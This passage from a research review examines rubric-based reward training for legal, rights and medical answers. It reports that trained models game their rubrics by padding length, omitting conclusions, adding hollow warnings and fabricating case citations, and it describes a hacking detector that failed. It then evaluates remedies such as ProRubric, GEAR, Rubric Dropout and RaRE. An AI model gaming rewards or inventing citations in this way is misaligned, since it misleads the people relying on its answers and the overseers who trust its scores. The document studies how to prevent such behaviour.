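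On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.072, mainly because most responses no longer reached a conclusion. The instructions required each response to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. About 66% of the remaining answers were correct, but about 35 answers are too few to show whether the model's legal ability had changed.

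The limit of 256 tokens per response may explain the missing conclusions, since the conclusion had to come last and many responses may have reached the limit before getting to it. Average length rose during training from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half. Longer responses kept earning more reward up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allowed.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility, but they also offer a proof that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under their reward. The proof shows less than that, because two responses with the same citations, jargon and length earn the same reward whether or not they reach a conclusion. The policy therefore has no reason to avoid conclusions unless they take up space. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave that for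 future work.

The extra citations weren't reliable either. In 84 responses from the trained model, a program found 12 case names, all of which passed a format check. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real 1986 US Supreme Court decision. But *Shoe v. Washington*, which looks just as odd, is probably a real case whose name the program cut short. A format check can't show which names refer to real cases.

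A score designed to detect reward hacking by measuring how much a response relied on sounding like a lawyer also failed, because it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score couldn't be used to identify the correct ones. A developer who monitors a rights reward by counting rights-related words would have the same problem.

The statute experiment also used a model based on Qwen3-8B, but it included rewards for correct work, and the score for applying the law held steady. The two studies used different questions and languages, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that rewarding correctness can prevent a collapse without preventing padding. Both results come from a single base model, and Sahoo and Shenk trained their model only once.

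### Mentioning a right without respecting it

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still favour a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was on items that require something to be present, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% was on items that require something to be absent, such as a false statement.

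The model trained under GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, satisfied 42.5% of "presence" items, weighted by importance, compared with 27.6% for the original model. For "absence" items, the weighted share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the rubric's weights, the first change added about 13 points to the total score out of 100, and the second subtracted less than 0.2. Training a policy on this rubric therefore does little to discourage errors if adding more content also adds more of them.

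The panel also compared the two models' responses without using the rubric. On 432 questions, a majority of the panel chose a winner both with and without it. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. Its responses were nearly three times as long as the original model's. Their average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

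The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have made the contrast look larger, because they told the judges to count false claims and mark down a response that lists many items but gets several wrong. On HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and more of the weight was on absence, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers also call their evidence correlational, because they didn't change the balance of the rubric and retrain the model.

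The closest medical equivalent to a rights criterion is a safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor. Responses went from satisfying 25.6% of these items to 60.4%, a larger increase than for any other type of item. But the panel's rating for safety fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, so the model had learned to include many more warnings without giving safer advice.

The criterion "mentions the right to appeal" has the same form as "advises the user to see a doctor", so it would probably be just as easy to satisfy superficially. This is an inference from medical advice, because these experiments didn't score respect for rights. Suppose the town refuses a permit the day before a protest. One answer tells the organiser which court can give an urgent ruling and that the application must arrive by 5 p.m. Another answer ends with "you may also have a right to appeal". Both satisfy the criterion,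 but an organiser who relied on the second could miss the chance to protest. An answer could also satisfy the criterion by mentioning a right to appeal that doesn't exist.

Adding more items of the same kind could make the problem worse. Suppose a rubric has nine items that each give credit for mentioning a different right, and one that gives credit for not exaggerating any of them. A stock paragraph that names all nine rights and exaggerates them scores 0.9. An answer that accurately explains the two rights that matter scores 0.3. Training would favour the stock paragraph, and the policy could learn to attach it to every answer.

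An answer can also cover the required topics and still reach a conclusion that violates a right. ChatGPT's answer in UDHRBench about medical experiments on a death row prisoner would satisfy a rubric that required only a discussion of consent, coercion and safeguards, but the human annotators judged that the answer undermined the prisoner's rights.

### Why no formula repairs a misled judge

Answer D to the original protest question is full of rights language and contains a fabricated citation. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a judge model gives it 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for rights, while a legal expert would give it 0.30 for each. Suppose also that the judge scores the other three answers correctly.

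| Rule | A | B | C | D (judge's scores) | D (expert's scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy, with a floor of 0.50 on rights | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |

With the judge's scores, D wins under all four rules. Changing the weights in the sum doesn't help much, since D wins at any weight on accuracy between about 0.11 and 0.67. Stricter floors can make things worse, since D is the only answer that passes if both floors are 0.60. Strict priority for rights would choose B instead, but B wrongly describes a valid ordinance as void.

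If GRPO compares these four answers using equal weights, D gets an advantage of 1.72 with the judge's scores and −1.73 with the expert's. Because of the judge's mistake, training would reinforce D more than any other answer in the group, when it should discourage D the most.

The formula can matter if the judge is wrong about only one criterion. Suppose the judge correctly gives D 0.30 for accuracy but wrongly gives it 0.90 for rights. D scores 0.60 under equal weights and still wins, but C wins under the other three rules. If the judge scores rights correctly and is wrong only about accuracy, D loses under all four.

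One feature of an answer can mislead a judge model about both criteria. For example, a fabricated ruling from a human rights court makes an answer look better researched and more respectful of rights. Having the same judge model score accuracy and respect for rights separately therefore offers little protection, because a single false citation can raise both scores.

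## Which changes to the reward reduce superficial compliance?

The remedy depends on why a superficial answer scores well. Points from easy criteria may offset a missed important one, the policy may learn what a fixed rubric always rewards, the judge model may be weak, or the rubric may be defective. Researchers have tested remedies for all four problems, mostly in medicine and science. Only one method in this section, graph-based aggregation, has results on legal questions, and none has results on respect for rights.

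### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

In a weighted checklist, a correct decision and a minor piece of advice can earn the same points, and the advice is usually easier to write. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect on medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a weighted sum of rubric items as the reward. A separate judge model then scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was based on rubrics written for each case. Appropriateness was based on criteria that doctors had written and training hadn't used, such as whether the answer clearly states the need for emergency care.

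Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The problem was visible in the reward before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could test a legal rubric the same way, by deleting the sentence in an answer that says a protest needs a permit and scoring the answer again.

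One remedy is conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of items only if the answer passes all of them. For the protest question, a group could contain three equally weighted items: the permit rule, the right of assembly, and how to challenge a refusal in time. Suppose the policy passes the first item 20% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, a ten-point improvement on any item adds 0.033 to the average reward. Under grouping, the policy gains most from improving its weakest item. Raising the first item to 30% adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, while raising one of the others to 100% adds only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018.

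ProRubric, the researchers' full method, uses a language model to sort a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer that meets the failure clause gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
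|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the checklist items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and requires no new groups, so a developer might try it first. On science questions, however, neither simple grouping nor an overall score recovered more than 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

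Even with ProRubric, appropriateness was 17 points lower than in the untrained model. ProRubric still adds its group scores together, so the policy can offset a failure in one group by passing another. Supervised training on example responses scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered accuracy on a separate science test by five points. A developer with a budget for legal experts should compare the benefit of improving the example answers with that of improving the reward.

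ProRubric sorts each checklist into groups once, before training, but the study didn't measure the resources its judge used during training. Larger groups also give GRPO less to learn from. When every item was in a single group, all the answers in a set received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets.

### Withholding credit for analysis of the wrong statute

Some rubric items deserve credit only if the answer has met a more basic one. An analysis of whether an ordinance restricts protest too much has little value if the ordinance is no longer in force. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), which builds these dependencies into the score.

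A language model reads the question and rubric before training and decides which items depend on others. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of an item's credit that remains if the more basic item fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for an item that applies only in certain circumstances, when those circumstances are absent. The adjusted score is:

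adjusted score = judge's score × (b + (1 − b) × λ)

Here b is the adjusted score of the more basic item. If an item depends on several others, GEAR multiplies by one such factor for each.

Suppose a rubric gives two points for citing the correct ordinance and three for analysing the right of assembly, with the citation as a strong prerequisite for the analysis. One answer analyses the right well but applies it to a repealed ordinance. The judge gives it 0.10 for the citation and 0.90 for the analysis. GEAR reduces the analysis score to 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 0.25. The table compares this answer with a plainer one about the current ordinance.

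| Answer | Citation | Rights analysis | Weighted sum | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repealed ordinance, thorough analysis | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Current ordinance, brief analysis | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The weighted sum scores the thorough analysis of the wrong law higher, and GEAR reverses the ranking. But GEAR links the two criteria in only one direction. An answer that cites the right ordinance but omits the right of assembly still gets full credit for the citation, so the developer would still need to set a minimum score for rights.

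Lv and colleagues tested GEAR on PLawBench, a benchmark of legal practice tasks with a scoring rubric for each problem. They used 200 case-analysis questions for training and 50 for testing. The rubrics for these questions averaged only four items. They compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with a hard gate, which removes all credit for an item if the item it depends on fails.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
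|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Each figure averages three training runs. GEAR also led by about six points when a judge from a different model family scored the answers. The hard gate did worse than the weighted sum, probably because one wrong verdict from the judge can erase credit that an answer has earned. On 300 human-labelled cases across law, medicine and writing, GEAR preserved about 65% of the deserved credit for dependent items, while the gate preserved 23%. A developer who uses an unreliable judge to enforce strict floors on accuracy and rights could lose deserved credit in the same way.

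The legal result is promising, but it isn't direct evidence of less superficial compliance. The test had only 50 questions and was scored with rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. However, the comparison measured how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, and no lawyers checked whether those answers were correct.

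GEAR adds only about four milliseconds per response after the judge has finished. A simpler method writes the condition into the rubric item, for example by giving credit for "analysing how the right of assembly limits the ordinance in force". Rewriting items this way raised the average score across the three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3.

Links to penalties need special care because GEAR shrinks penalties as well as credit. If a penalty for exaggerating a right depends on citing the correct ordinance, an answer that gets the ordinance wrong is penalized less for the exaggeration. Human reviewers judged 91.7% of 180 GEAR links valid, but they didn't check how many links were missing.

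### What a citation database can settle

GEAR helps in the protest example only if the judge notices that the ordinance has been repealed. If the judge wrongly gave the citation 0.90, the answer's total would rise from 0.19 to 0.86. A program that looks up citations in a database of cases and legislation could catch some of these errors. It can settle three questions fairly reliably:

- Does a case with this name, court and date exist?
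- Do the quoted words appear in the judgment?
- Has a higher court overturned the ruling, or has the legislature repealed the statute, if the database records later history?

The third check matters for rights because rulings on them can change quickly. An answer that cites the High Court's 2024 declaration in Jesse Quaye's case would pass the first two checks, even though the Court of Appeal set the declaration aside in 2025.

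A database check can't show that a case supports the point it is cited for. An answer could quote Lord Reed's reasons in *Bank Mellat* word for word and present them as the UK Supreme Court's decision. The case and the quotation are real, but Lord Reed dissented on the result. The check also can't show whether the case applies to the user's facts, or whether the answer left out a more important ruling. Those questions still need a lawyer or a judge model that has read the case.

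A citation that is missing from the database isn't necessarily fabricated. Suppose the database contains 95% of real cases and no fabricated ones. If 10 of every 100 citations are fabricated, a program that flags missing citations will flag those 10 and about 4.5 real ones, so about 69% of the flagged citations are fabricated. If training reduces the number of fabrications to 2 in 100, the program will flag those 2 and about 4.9 real ones. Most of its flags are then wrong, and penalizing every flag would teach the policy to avoid genuine but obscure cases.

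Penalizing citations that are missing from a legal database could make the accuracy score conflict with the rights score. If the database held only domestic judgments, the check would flag real rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and the policy would lose accuracy points for citing human rights law. A safer reward would give extra credit only for confirmed citations, count each one once, and send unconfirmed ones for further checking.

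### When the policy can predict the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same features at every training step. If many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, the policy can learn to start every answer with the same tidy summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that summary a less reliable source of reward by removing a random share of the rubric items from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The method requires no extra calls to the judge.

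To measure reward hacking, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The researchers looked for the point at which the two scores moved in opposite directions. A constant error, such as a judge always scoring ten points too low, would shift that judge's whole curve but couldn't make it fall while the other rises.

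The stronger judge can also make errors, and these could change as the policy's style changes. For example, it might give long answers lower scores even when their content is good. The divergence is therefore strong evidence of reward hacking, but not proof.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an eight-billion-parameter policy. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Items removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
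|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the best late average with dropout, so dropout does not replace saving checkpoints. Results for smaller models were mixed, and in medicine, removing 60% of the items was slightly worse than removing none. The experiments used only one run per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

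Dropout makes some rewards noisier than others. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points because it passes a single item worth four, and another leads by four because it passes four items worth one each. If the program keeps each item with probability one half, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is two for the first and one for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise makes the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy only one item, though they don't claim to have shown that this is why dropout helps.

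For legal answers, the four-point item might be whether the permit rule applies. Dropout would make the reward for getting it right less consistent too, and mistakes about it would not affect the reward in half the training steps. It would probably be safer to keep essential items on law and rights in every step and apply dropout only to the rest, but this variant needs testing.

Dropout has less effect when items overlap. If three items reward a mention of the right of assembly, dropping each item independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together, so it removes all three about 50% of the time. It improved the stronger judge's scores late in training, in both subjects and at every model size. POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which the sampled answers differ, scored 27.0 in medicine,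 below the 28.2 for ordinary training. This is a reason to be cautious about SAW, which also gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary.

### When the judge model is weak

A developer can replace a weak judge or combine several. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with each of five judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score by about as much as training with the worst judge had.

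Averaging two judges' ratings didn't solve the problem. The policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone as judge scored 0.338, and the one trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone scored 0.296. A policy trained on the average of their ratings scored 0.307, well below the DeepSeek policy.

Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), makes two changes. The first gives more weight to a confident judge, using the probabilities it assigns to each rating from 1 to 5:

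weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

If one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its average rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

The second change is to ignore answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical experiments, the threshold was a gap of 1.2 points. RaRE replaces a disputed answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, so GRPO gives that answer an advantage of zero.

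| Training judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (best single judge) | Its own rating | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disputed answers ignored | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted, disputed answers ignored | 0.364 |

Most of the improvement came from ignoring disputed answers, but the score depended heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 of the test questions, training with Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.330 at the chosen threshold, 0.301 at a slightly stricter one and 0.273 at a slightly looser one. Since Liu and colleagues chose the medical threshold using these questions, the table may overstate the gain. In science, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant over five runs.

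GPT-4o-mini served as a judge during training and also scored the final medical answers, but RaRE still ranked first when a judge from another model family scored them. The evidence for RaRE is based on overall scores, so it doesn't show how much superficial compliance the method removed.

Ignoring disagreement is particularly risky in law and rights. Suppose an answer cites an invented human rights ruling. One judge spots the fabrication and rates the answer 1, while the other believes the citation and rates it 5. RaRE ignores the answer, so training doesn't discourage the fabrication. If both judges miss the fabrication, they agree on a high rating and training reinforces it. A developer could send disputed answers to a lawyer or a citation check, but this would require a second judge for every answer and expert time for the disputed ones.

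### When the rubric is defective

No method of combining scores can restore a requirement that the rubric omits. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for these gaps before training. One model writes an answer that should pass every item but has a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid requirements remain. The process can repeat for up to seven rounds.

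For the protest question, the attack could be a vague mention of a right to appeal, and the repair could require the correct court and deadline.

On general tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, chat and safety, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a bad answer. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, and an attacker with no information about a right can't expose its absence. If the judge mistakes an accurate statement of a limit on a right for a defect, the repair will add that mistake to the rubric.

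*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric during training. Fan and Yoon first show that a judge can easily credit missing content. They took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited on a rubric item and deleted everything that satisfied that item. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. This deletion test would be an easy way to check a rights judge before training.

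MetaRubric has the judge score each item on whether the answer satisfies the requirement, contains the necessary content and supports it with evidence. The item's credit is the lowest of the three scores.

The method also pairs each question with a version that changes one important fact. In a legal question, for example, the protest could have eight people instead of thirty, which would expose a policy that always says a permit is necessary. Separately, a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, which tests whether the response contains the relevant facts.

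After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of items that the policy often fails and proposes clearer wording. It accepts new wording only if the wording keeps the original requirement and improves the judge's agreement with reference judgements on separate cases. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, was 6 to 20 points higher than with GRPO and a fixed judge, depending on the model. The gains on HealthBench-Hard were about 2.5 to 3.2 points.

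These checks require more work from the judge. They also need reliable reference judgements, which for rights should come from human rights lawyers, not the training judge.
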